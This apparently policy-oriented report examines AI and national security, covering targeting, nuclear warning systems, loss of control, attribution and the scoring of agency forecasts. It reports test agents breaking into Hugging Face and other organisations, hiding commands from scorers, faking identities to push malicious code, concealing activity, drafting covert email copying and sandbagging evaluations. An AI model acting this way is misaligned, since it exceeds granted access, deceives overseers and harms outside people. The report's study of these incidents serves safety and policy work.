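Faster targeting is the best-supported part of this argument. The American agencies wrote in March 2026 that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, and Anthropic's September report describes attempts to go further. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software that ranked the order in which to suppress an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts, and later loaded a scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan. A small team of Russian freelancers worked on a drone swarm that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval.

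These cases show what people are trying to build, but what they build does not always work. A group in Yemen used Claude to write missile guidance software, but Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service, and its one test firing apparently failed. The Russian team tested its software in simulation and on real circuit boards, but Anthropic did not report any use in battle.

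Faster targeting can lead to a larger war. Suppose one country can find and destroy its rival's missiles and headquarters within minutes. The rival may then fear losing them before it can respond, so it moves its missiles in a crisis or lets local commanders fire without waiting for orders. The first country sees these preparations and may conclude that an attack is coming. This can happen even if neither side wants war, because both have to act before they can find out what the other intends.

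Some historical evidence suggests that escalation is not automatic. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and damaged or destroyed several strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Jones argues more generally that nuclear weapons no longer deter conventional attacks on the countries that own them. If so, a single drone attack may be less dangerous than people once feared, but there may also be many more attacks, each with some chance of escalating.

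AI could also influence military decisions by advising commanders. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, five language models played the governments of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and their choices in the simulation had no real consequences. The study is a good reason not to let a language model make a government's decisions in a crisis, but it is weak evidence of what happens when an officer can reject an AI system's advice.

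Leaders have the least time to decide when the warning is of a nuclear attack, because a long-range missile can fly between Russia and the United States in about half an hour. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If software had passed the warning straight to Soviet leaders as a confirmed attack, they would have had only minutes to find the mistake.

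Better software might also have prevented that mistake. An AI system could compare satellite and radar data faster than a person, and might identify a false alarm while there was still time to check. Human error can cause false alarms too, as in 1979, when American screens showed a huge Soviet attack because someone had put training data into the live warning system. Officers realised it was false when other sensors showed nothing.

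Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test such a system. Engineers have to use simulations, so the software could fail in a situation they did not think of. The software's users might also trust it too much after years of accurate reports about ordinary events.

Some governments have set limits on the use of AI in nuclear decisions. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy required humans to be involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Their statement did not cover the warning systems and analysis a leader would rely on, and outsiders cannot easily check whether either country keeps to it.

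The public evidence therefore supports the claims that AI speeds up targeting and that automated warning systems can make serious mistakes, but the claim that AI has made nuclear war more likely is still an inference. Classified records could change that judgement considerably, because they would show how much each country already relies on AI in its warning systems and how often those systems have been wrong.

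## Can an AI system be a security threat when no one intends harm?

An intelligence service that suspects a terrorist plot can intercept messages, recruit informants and watch what the suspects buy. These methods find very little when an AI system causes harm that nobody planned, because there are no suspects. A government can't deter the system by threatening to retaliate either. British officials, who score malicious risks partly by the attackers' intent, would have no intent to assess.

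Analysts could assess an AI system's propensity, or tendency to behave in a certain way, instead of its intent. They can measure a propensity without deciding whether the system wants anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the follow-up to the scientific review that thirty countries commissioned, gives three conditions for a serious loss of control. The system needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them in ways that undermine human control, and a setting that gives it the access to do so. These conditions are similar to the capability, intent and opportunity that analysts look for in a terrorist group, with propensity in place of intent.

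Testers can run the same model a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves, which they cannot do with a terrorist. But models now regularly recognise that they are in a test, according to the same report, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A model that shows no misbehaviour may therefore be safe, or it may have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

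### Passive and active loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing a system properly, from active loss of control, in which the system undermines their oversight. For example, engineers at an electricity company would passively lose control if they approved an AI system's switching plans every few minutes and gradually stopped reading them.

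There is some evidence that the passive version is beginning. The 2026 edition cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without AI after working with it for several months. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These are modest effects in ordinary work, far from a society that can no longer govern itself. An intelligence agency would find them hard to warn about, because there is no attack and people have chosen to use the system. The passive version is closest to a vulnerability, which a hostile state could exploit if it learned that nobody was reading the switching plans.

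The 2026 edition's section on loss of control deals only with the active version. It covers situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for managing such incidents, with one part on containing and neutralising the system and another on making infrastructure and institutions resilient beforehand. The difference between costly and impossible matters a great deal to emergency planners, because containment is only useful if recovery is still possible. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, in which case nobody would be left to respond.

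In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs". The models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Five months after the report, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real companies and people.

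### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to an estimate by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reported in AND Magazine's *Part 2*. METR also found that 1,206 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

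OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The newspaper reports that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure.

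The attack shows that AI agents can damage an outside company without orders from anyone, and that the agents' owner can miss it for days. It doesn't show that the agents had any goal beyond doing well in the test. The investigators found that agents disguised their commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, but thought the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. People also regained control, so the attack doesn't meet the 2026 report's definition unless the clean-up counts as extremely costly. It comes closer to a United Nations scientific panel's looser definition, which requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system.

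### AISI's 122 test runs

Later that month, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident while testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, which it ran 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a real volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and it ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

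Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3 percent). Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating AISI's numbers as failure rates for products on sale. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The runs also weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

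AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task. AISI also never told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought models trained to behave well wouldn't need telling. But the misleading instructions can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it.

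AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. This makes the case much weaker evidence of deliberate deception than it first appears. It is better evidence that a model can deceive people without anyone asking it to. AISI said it had not previously seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world.

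### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, with the first breach more than three months earlier, in April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) also reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. People had set up the tests badly, as at AISI, so the breaches are weak evidence of how often the models would do this in normal use.

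Such events may be very rare in better conditions. According to an industry-sponsored article summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a laboratory found six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. The two figures come from different tests, and neither is a general rate for AI agents.

Agents also reached government websites. Siew (2026) wrote in *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* that agents had infiltrated Australian government sites, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed American ones over the summer. These cases show that an agent can reach a public service while working on something else. The consequences are harder to judge because "infiltrated" can mean many things. An agent that opens a login page on a Medicare portal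 has done far less than one that reads patients' claims.

OpenAI disclosed a near miss on 18 November. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

Companies may have told the agencies about other incidents in confidence. A classified list could show that such behaviour is more common than the public cases suggest, or that it almost never happens outside tests.

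### What the cyber agencies did

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the incidents on 4 August, the day AISI published its account. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called them "a serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. He mentioned "human-like deceptive behaviour" but did not claim that the models meant harm, and the statement did not discuss individual cases.

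Whitehouse wanted developers and users to have strong safeguards from the start, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected. He warned that organisations cannot rely only on detecting incidents after they happen. The AISI case supports this warning, because general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the unauthorised activity began. On 20 August the centre also advised organisations to limit what agents can reach and to keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

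CISA (2026) had already announced joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to a passage of the guidance quoted by TinyFish, a software vendor, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put containment and easy recovery ahead of efficiency.

In October, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and NIST (the government's standards institute), published ten voluntary practices for what they call "control incidents" and Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, calls rogue agent incidents. According to Eurasia Review, a control incident is a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from its operator or an adversary. The guidance is mainly for organisations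 that train and test such agents.

The agencies have a category for security incidents in which nobody intended harm, but it will be difficult to apply in the first hours of an incident. The definition excludes cases in which an outsider fed the agent malicious instructions, and according to the article that Lebanon24 summarises, responders often don't know that early why an agent acted as it did. They may have to respond before they have worked out who or what was responsible.

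### Working out who did it

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down several American ports. Analysts suspect a hostile state, a criminal group or an employee, and they put the probability that an uncontrolled AI system did it at 1 percent. They then find traces in the port computers that are ten times more likely if such a system did it than if anyone else did.

Out of 10,000 such attacks, an uncontrolled AI system would be responsible for 100 and someone else for 9,900. If the traces appear in half of the AI cases, they appear in a twentieth of the others, which makes 50 AI cases and 495 other cases. An uncontrolled AI system would therefore be responsible for about 9 percent of the 545 attacks with these traces.

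The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence:

0.01 / 0.99 × 10 = 0.101

Odds of 0.101 to 1 are a probability of 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9 percent. If nobody listed an uncontrolled AI system as a hypothesis, its starting probability is in effect zero, and multiplying it by ten leaves it at zero. No evidence can raise it until the analysts add the hypothesis.

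The table shows how much the starting figure matters. The second clue is as strong as the first and independent of it.

| Starting probability of an uncontrolled AI system | After one clue | After two clues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not on the list) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |

Before July 2026, an analyst could have defended a starting estimate very close to zero for the chance that a cyberattack had no person behind it. That estimate is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into a real company without being told to, although people are still behind most cyberattacks.

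Clues this strong may be hard to find. The Chinese group GTG-1002 had Claude do 80 to 90 percent of the work in its spying campaign, so the campaign's traces would look much like those of an agent acting alone. Great speed and odd mistakes help investigators tell an AI attack from a human one, but they do little to show whether a state is using the AI system or it is uncontrolled. To determine that, investigators probably need the developer's records, though at Hugging Face the developer itself did not know for six days.

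A 9 percent chance that the obvious suspect is innocent matters a lot if the response would be a military strike. But an American analyst would have to call that chance "very unlikely", and a busy minister might stop reading there.

### RAND's exercises on a rogue AI attack

RAND researchers put officials in almost this position in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in the spring of 2025. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere, played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours.

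In the first stage of the exercise, a cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second stage, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer networks worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

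In the first stage, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces in case China also acted against Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped control, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess would have been very damaging.

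Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These options are useful for the analyst in the port example because they don't require anyone to decide whether 9 percent is high or low.

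In the second stage, the players wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In one run they pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to organise a response. They disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy infected machines. All four groups thought that a channel to China for this kind of emergency should be set up in advance.

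Smith and colleagues don't claim that such an attack is likely. Their scenario assumed a loss of control, so the players' difficulties show what would be hard about handling one, not how probable it is. They also solved the players' biggest problem by telling them in the second stage that AI agents were responsible, which people in a real crisis might never be told.

Three RAND Europe exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials used a different scenario, in which criminals misused a model that the government had paid for. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players lost time debating whether they were in a national crisis, because no one had agreed in advance what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model.

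### How prepared are governments?

RAND Europe had warned about both problems in July 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) called for a shared definition of loss of control and found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that governments depended on developers to test and monitor their own models, with few independent checks. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls were necessary but might not be enough, and containment might fail if a system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

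Incidents in the summer of 2026 support the point about detection. OpenAI took days to notice what its agents had done, and AISI caught its own incident with a monitoring system it had not designed for that purpose. The evidence on containment is more encouraging, since AISI stopped everything within an hour of finding out. Somani and colleagues also wanted governments to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies and to track large computing resources. Both measures would give officials information without relying on companies to share it.

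The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is an early attempt to set the missing thresholds. It adapts the indicators that intelligence agencies use to warn of an attack and arranges them in levels. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products in use, level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

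The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It came from a test rather than a product in use, which suggests a low level. But it caused measurable harm and the agents tried to hide what they were doing, which suggests level 4. The scale needs to give more weight to what companies do with their most capable models before release.

### Is an AI agent like an insider?

Security departments have long worried about insiders, people who damage an organisation through access it gave them. These include careless employees as well as spies, so an insider threat doesn't require bad intent. After its own incident, AISI warned that capable agents in research or "privileged-access" settings could cause harm by going beyond what they have permission to do, which nearly fits the definition of an insider.

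The comparison is useful for prevention. A bank does not let one employee both request and approve a large payment, and it can apply the same rule to an agent. Under the American guidance from October, organisations should keep records that an agent cannot alter, including records of actions the system blocked. Blocked attempts can warn investigators, just as they would if a spy tried several locked doors.

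The comparison with human insiders is much less useful for working out which AI agent will cause trouble. Vetting officers look at debts, loyalties and past conduct, and employees know they could go to prison. An AI agent has no debts and cannot be arrested. A company that hires a spy usually has only one, but every copy of a model may share the same fault, and at Hugging Face hundreds of agents acted together. Investigators can, however, read much of what an agent wrote while it was working and run the same situation again to see whether it repeats the behaviour, which counterintelligence officers cannot do with a human spy.

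### Or is it just bad software?

Some critics think talk of rogue AI hides ordinary engineering failures. Tris Simondsen, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), wrote that the models in the AISI tests were "simply ruthlessly optimizing the math we gave them" in a badly specified environment. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, also urges scepticism about claims that models have "gone rogue".

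This view has considerable merit. People left the internet open, switched off filters and wrote faulty instructions. Many of the remedies are ordinary, such as limiting access and checking code before accepting it. Talk of rebellious machines could also let companies avoid blame for careless testing.

But the explanation doesn't remove the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists goal misspecification, in which a system pursues a badly specified target in ways nobody wanted, as one of the ways a system becomes misaligned. Simondsen is therefore describing a recognised cause of active loss of control, in less alarming words. The agent in AISI's case also responded to people in a way an ordinary software bug doesn't. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Defenders have to plan for that behaviour much as they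 would for a human opponent, even if there is no malice behind it.

The disagreement is about whether good engineering will still be enough as the models improve. Critics can point out that it mostly worked at AISI, where an alert volunteer and an alarm were sufficient. AISI was less comfortable, because several outcomes depended on somebody being careful rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with the models. If she is right, better containment will help mainly against the kinds of behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

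## How accurate have the agencies' published forecasts about AI been?

British agencies have published more AI forecasts that outsiders can check than American agencies have. Most of the British forecasts come from three papers, which use the official British probability scale. The UK government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* in October 2023, just before Britain's AI safety summit. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covers the following two years, in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. All three papers draw partly on secret intelligence.

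### A rule for scoring them

A forecast counts as borne out if the agency gave an event a more than 50 percent chance and it happened by the deadline, or a less than 50 percent chance and it didn't. A prediction with no probability word counts as above 50 percent. A forecast was too cautious if events went further than the agency expected, and too strong if they fell short. Nobody can judge a forecast that has no deadline or measurable outcome, or judge one before its deadline unless events have already settled it.

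Only real-world events count. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown an ability but hasn't attacked anyone. If a test spreads into a real company's systems, it counts.

Some of the deadlines are ambiguous, because "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year. The 2023 paper also refers to "the next 18 months", which would end in about April 2025. Forecasts in the NCSC's January 2024 assessment run for two years, to January 2026, unless it gives another date.

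| Forecast | Date | Deadline | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government: generative AI "unlikely" (25–35%) to fully automate hacking | Oct 2023 | About April 2025 | No public case by then | Borne out |
| UK government: open-source models "highly unlikely" (10–20%) to overtake the best commercial ones | Oct 2023 | About April 2025 | They stayed months behind | Borne out |
| UK government: progress "unlikely" (25–35%) to slow | Oct 2023 | About April 2025 | Models kept improving quickly | Borne out |
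| UK government: synthetic media "could" be a large share of online content (no range) | Oct 2023 | 2026 | No threshold to test it against | Cannot be judged |
| NCSC: AI will "almost certainly" (95–100%) increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks | Jan 2024 | Jan 2026 | Serious incidents rose, but AI's share is unknown | Cannot be judged |
| NCSC: more advanced uses of AI "unlikely" (25–35%) | Jan 2024 | Start of 2025 | No clear public case until September 2025 | Borne out |
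| NCSC: the threat will come from better versions of existing methods (no range) | Jan 2024 | Jan 2026 | The NCSC reported mostly that | Borne out |
| NCSC: only attackers with money, skill and quality data will benefit from AI in sophisticated attacks (no range) | Jan 2024 | Jan 2026 | GTG-1002 used an ordinary commercial model | Too cautious |
| NCSC: fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" (25–35%) | May 2025 | 2027 | Undirected AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Too cautious |
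| NCSC: AI hacking tools "highly likely" (80–90%) to reach a wider range of attackers | May 2025 | 2027 | Anthropic found them in use by every class of attacker it investigated | Borne out |
| NCSC: AI will "almost certainly" (95–100%) shorten the time from a flaw's disclosure to its use | May 2025 | 2027 | Deadline ahead, and AI's effect is hard to isolate | Cannot be judged |
| US agencies: governments "likely" (55–80%) to use technologies including generative AI for repression abroad | 2024 | "Next several years" | No fixed date | Cannot be judged |
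| US Director of National Intelligence: AI "will likely" (55–80%) accelerate cyber threats | March 2026 | None | No baseline | Cannot be judged |
| Five Eyes cyber agencies: frontier models to exceed industry expectations (no range) | June 2026 | "Months" | The agencies did not state those expectations | Cannot be judged |

Six of the fourteen forecasts were borne out, two were too cautious and none was clearly too strong. The other six cannot be judged.

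### The safer predictions

The three successful forecasts from 2023 were sensible but not very bold. The UK government pointed out in its paper that private companies had most of the researchers, money and computing power, so they would probably keep their lead over open-source developers for another eighteen months. It also noted that progress since 2020 had greatly outpaced expert expectations, which was a good reason not to predict a slowdown.

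The NCSC's forecast that AI would mainly improve existing attack methods has also held up. According to Insurance Times, the agency's 2025 annual review found that attackers had largely used AI this way. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that a year later the NCSC had still not seen AI enable a new class of attack in the real world. However, the NCSC is reporting on its own forecast, and it can only describe the attacks it knows about.

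In January 2024 the NCSC graded how much AI would help three types of attacker with each stage of an attack. It used its top grade, "significant uplift", only for the help novices would get with phishing and similar tricks. It expected AI not to help novices move through a network after breaking in. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a later annual review described fully automated phishing campaigns aimed at chosen victims. These campaigns fit the general forecast, but they don't show that novices gained the most, because experts can automate phishing too.

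The NCSC was wrong about what attackers would need. It wrote in 2024 that training AI on quality data would "remain crucial" for using it effectively in cyber operations, and it thought that some states might have enough malware to train their own models. The Chinese group GTG-1002 instead used a programming tool that Anthropic sold to the public. Good data still mattered, because Anthropic had used it to train the model, but the attackers didn't need any of their own.

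### Did attackers still need skilled people?

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment says that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks are unlikely to 2027. This is the assessment's easiest forecast to test, but it appears several pages after the six key judgements at the front. The NCSC then says, without qualification, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". The two statements are not quite consistent, because "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 percent chance of full automation, and therefore the same chance that skilled people will not be needed.

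GTG-1002's campaign came to light four months later and fits the forecast, though only just, because people still made the main decisions.

The 32-step laboratory test in April 2026 did not settle whether the NCSC's forecast was accurate. The model started inside the simulated network, so its attack was neither end-to-end nor real. Someone could still argue that the test counts, because the NCSC wrote about the "development" of automated attacks, and development happens in laboratories.

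In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face without a skilled hacker directing them. The attack came fourteen months after the NCSC's assessment and well before its deadline, so the forecast counts as too cautious.

A gentler verdict is defensible. The NCSC was writing about hostile groups that use AI, whereas OpenAI had given its agents a hacking test and a great deal of computing power. The assessment's glossary also doesn't define "advanced". If the forecast covers only deliberate attacks by hostile groups, as the NCSC probably intended, it remains open, because no public case shows such a group working entirely without skilled people. But the claim that skilled people must stay involved is partly about what AI systems can do, and the agents at Hugging Face managed without them.

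### Why the count of attacks doesn't settle much

The NCSC's most confident forecast in January 2024 was about the volume and impact of attacks. Its incident figures might seem to confirm it. According to CPO Magazine, the number of "nationally significant" incidents the NCSC handled rose from 89 one year to 204 the next, while total cases stayed about the same.

But the forecast was about AI's effect, and the figures don't show how many of these attacks would have happened without it. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that officials attributed the increase in the most serious attacks to ransomware and Britain's growing dependence on digital systems. An increase in impact with no change in the number of cases would also support only half of the forecast.

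In the following year, to August 2026, the NCSC counted only 80 nationally significant incidents out of 337 that needed its support, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). The fall is puzzling because AI models became much better at hacking during that year. If AI had caused the earlier rise, one might expect the number to keep rising. As late as April, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had called the number of incidents "fairly steady" (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*). Defences may have improved, attackers may have done less damage, or the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents. Until the reason is clear, we can't infer much about AI from either the rise or the fall.

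### American forecasts

The American agencies have published much less that can be checked. In their 2024 assessment, they said governments were likely to use intrusive technologies, including generative AI, for transnational repression, which means threatening or harassing a government's critics abroad. Defense One considers this trend well underway, but its evidence is about disinformation on social media, which is a different activity even if some of the same governments are responsible.

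In 2025 the agencies wrote that China had a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The statement describes China's ambition, so it would be accurate even if China failed to achieve it.

In 2024 Brett Holmgren, then the head of intelligence at the US State Department, told Congress that generative AI would "essentially lower the barrier" to election interference for groups with few resources. Two years later, there was no meaningful discussion of the subject in the intelligence agencies' annual assessment or the Senate hearing on it, according to Defense One. The public therefore can't tell whether analysts think the warning came true, or whether they still hold that view.

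### Which way do the errors run?

In both clear errors, AI became useful to attackers sooner, or with less human help, than the NCSC expected. The NCSC also revised its own forecasts toward a greater role for AI. In January 2024 it thought AI would mainly help attackers deceive people, and that finding software flaws would still rely on human expertise in the near term. By May 2025 it considered AI-assisted work on software flaws the most significant development to come.

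Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, though. If the NCSC were equally likely to err in either direction, two wrong forecasts would both be too cautious one time in four. The two errors also have much the same cause, which is that commercial models improved quickly.

The probabilities themselves look reasonable. The table contains four judged events that the British papers called unlikely. With an average chance of about 30 percent each, roughly one of the four should have happened:

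4 × 0.30 = 1.2

One of the four forecasts that gave a probability failed. Some failures are expected, because events called "unlikely" should sometimes happen. This is a rough check, because three of the four forecasts concern advanced or automated hacking and so tend to succeed or fail together. The statements made without a probability did worse, since one of the two failed. The NCSC should have attached a probability to its claim about data.

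The scoring also makes underestimates much easier to detect than exaggerations. A single event can show that an agency underestimated AI, as the Hugging Face attack did. Showing that an agency exaggerated when it said AI would increase cyberattacks requires knowing how many there would have been without AI. Agencies also have a reason to overstate dangers, because people blame them more for a missed attack than for a false alarm. So the lack of forecasts marked "too strong" is not good evidence that the agencies never exaggerate.

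Raising every estimate of danger from AI in response would be a mistake, because the agencies' record is almost entirely about hacking and can't be used to correct forecasts about pathogens. In the 2025 laboratory trial on biology, experts and practised forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated how often beginners with AI would succeed by a factor of about five.

The table also leaves out questions the agencies didn't ask. The 2023 paper defines a threat as a "malicious risk involving an actor with intent". It mentions mishaps and unpredictable AI systems, but gives no probability for an attack that no person ordered. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* explains that a separate discussion paper, released at the same time, dealt with loss of control. The Hugging Face attack therefore counts against a forecast about criminals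 and spies, because the agencies had published no forecast about loss of control, the danger it illustrated.

### Why there is so little to score

Many of the agencies' statements could hardly turn out to be wrong. Five of the six key judgements in the NCSC's May 2025 assessment use "almost certainly", usually about something vague or already happening. For example, AI will almost certainly "continue" to make parts of a cyber intrusion more efficient, and keeping up with AI will almost certainly be "critical". The assessment also gives a remote chance, at most 5 percent, that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. That forecast would be correct if even one small company lacked access.

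A "realistic possibility" means a 40 to 50 percent chance, so a forecast that uses the phrase looks about equally accurate whether or not the event happens. The NCSC used it for the chance that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if cyber defences lagged behind or stayed the same.

The condition is fair, because a warning may prevent what it predicts. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service, which tells organisations about suspected attacks, rose by 52 percent in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. If such measures helped reduce the number of serious incidents in 2026, the agency's warnings were useful, but its forecast looks less accurate as a result. Nobody can measure this effect from the published figures.

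The NCSC's newest forecasts should be easier to check. It published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028, alongside its latest annual review. The review forecasts that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast specifies an event, a place and a date, although people may still disagree about what makes malware "AI-powered".

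Even for this forecast, secondary sources report different probabilities. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports "highly likely", or 80 to 90 percent, while techUK's summary reports "likely", or 55 to 75 percent. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2028 will need the original wording.

Ministers and agencies also choose which judgements the public sees. When Pat McFadden, then a senior minister, presented the May 2025 assessment at a cyber security conference, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment" (Tech Monitor). Outsiders can't know how many other assessments stayed secret, or whether those were more accurate. Secret evidence could change the verdicts in the table. If an agency knows of a hostile group that ran a fully automated attack in 2024, the 2023 forecast on hacking was too cautious as well.

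## What are the arguments for treating advanced AI as a national security matter?

Most of the agencies' forecasts that outsiders can check are about hacking, but the case for treating advanced AI as a national security matter also rests on broader claims about power, theft, surprise and what only governments can do. Supporters often make these claims together, but each points to a different policy, and a reader can accept one without the others.

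### Decisive advantage

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an early and strong statement of the view that AI will decide which countries are powerful. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people across most intellectual work, could plausibly arrive by 2027. Millions of copies could then do AI research, and he expected them to make about ten years of progress in one. He compared the first country to build AGI to the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, whose better sensors and guided weapons helped it defeat a large Iraqi army within weeks. He has a financial interest in the subject, because he founded a firm that invests in AI.

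His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will be able to do most of the work of inventing new weapons, planning cyberattacks and running industries.
2. The first state with such AI could get far ahead before its rivals catch up.
3. A state that far ahead could coerce or disarm the others.

Therefore, governments should treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security.

The second premise is the hardest to establish. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that people generally consider China's frontier AI to be about seven months behind America's. If progress is steady, China will match each American advance seven months later, and a lead that short is unlikely to be decisive. But if AI makes research ten times faster once it reaches a certain level, as Aschenbrenner expected, the United States would make 70 months' worth of ordinary progress, nearly six years, before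 China reached that level. If AI only doubled the speed of research, the United States would make 14 months' worth. The argument therefore depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, which researchers still dispute.

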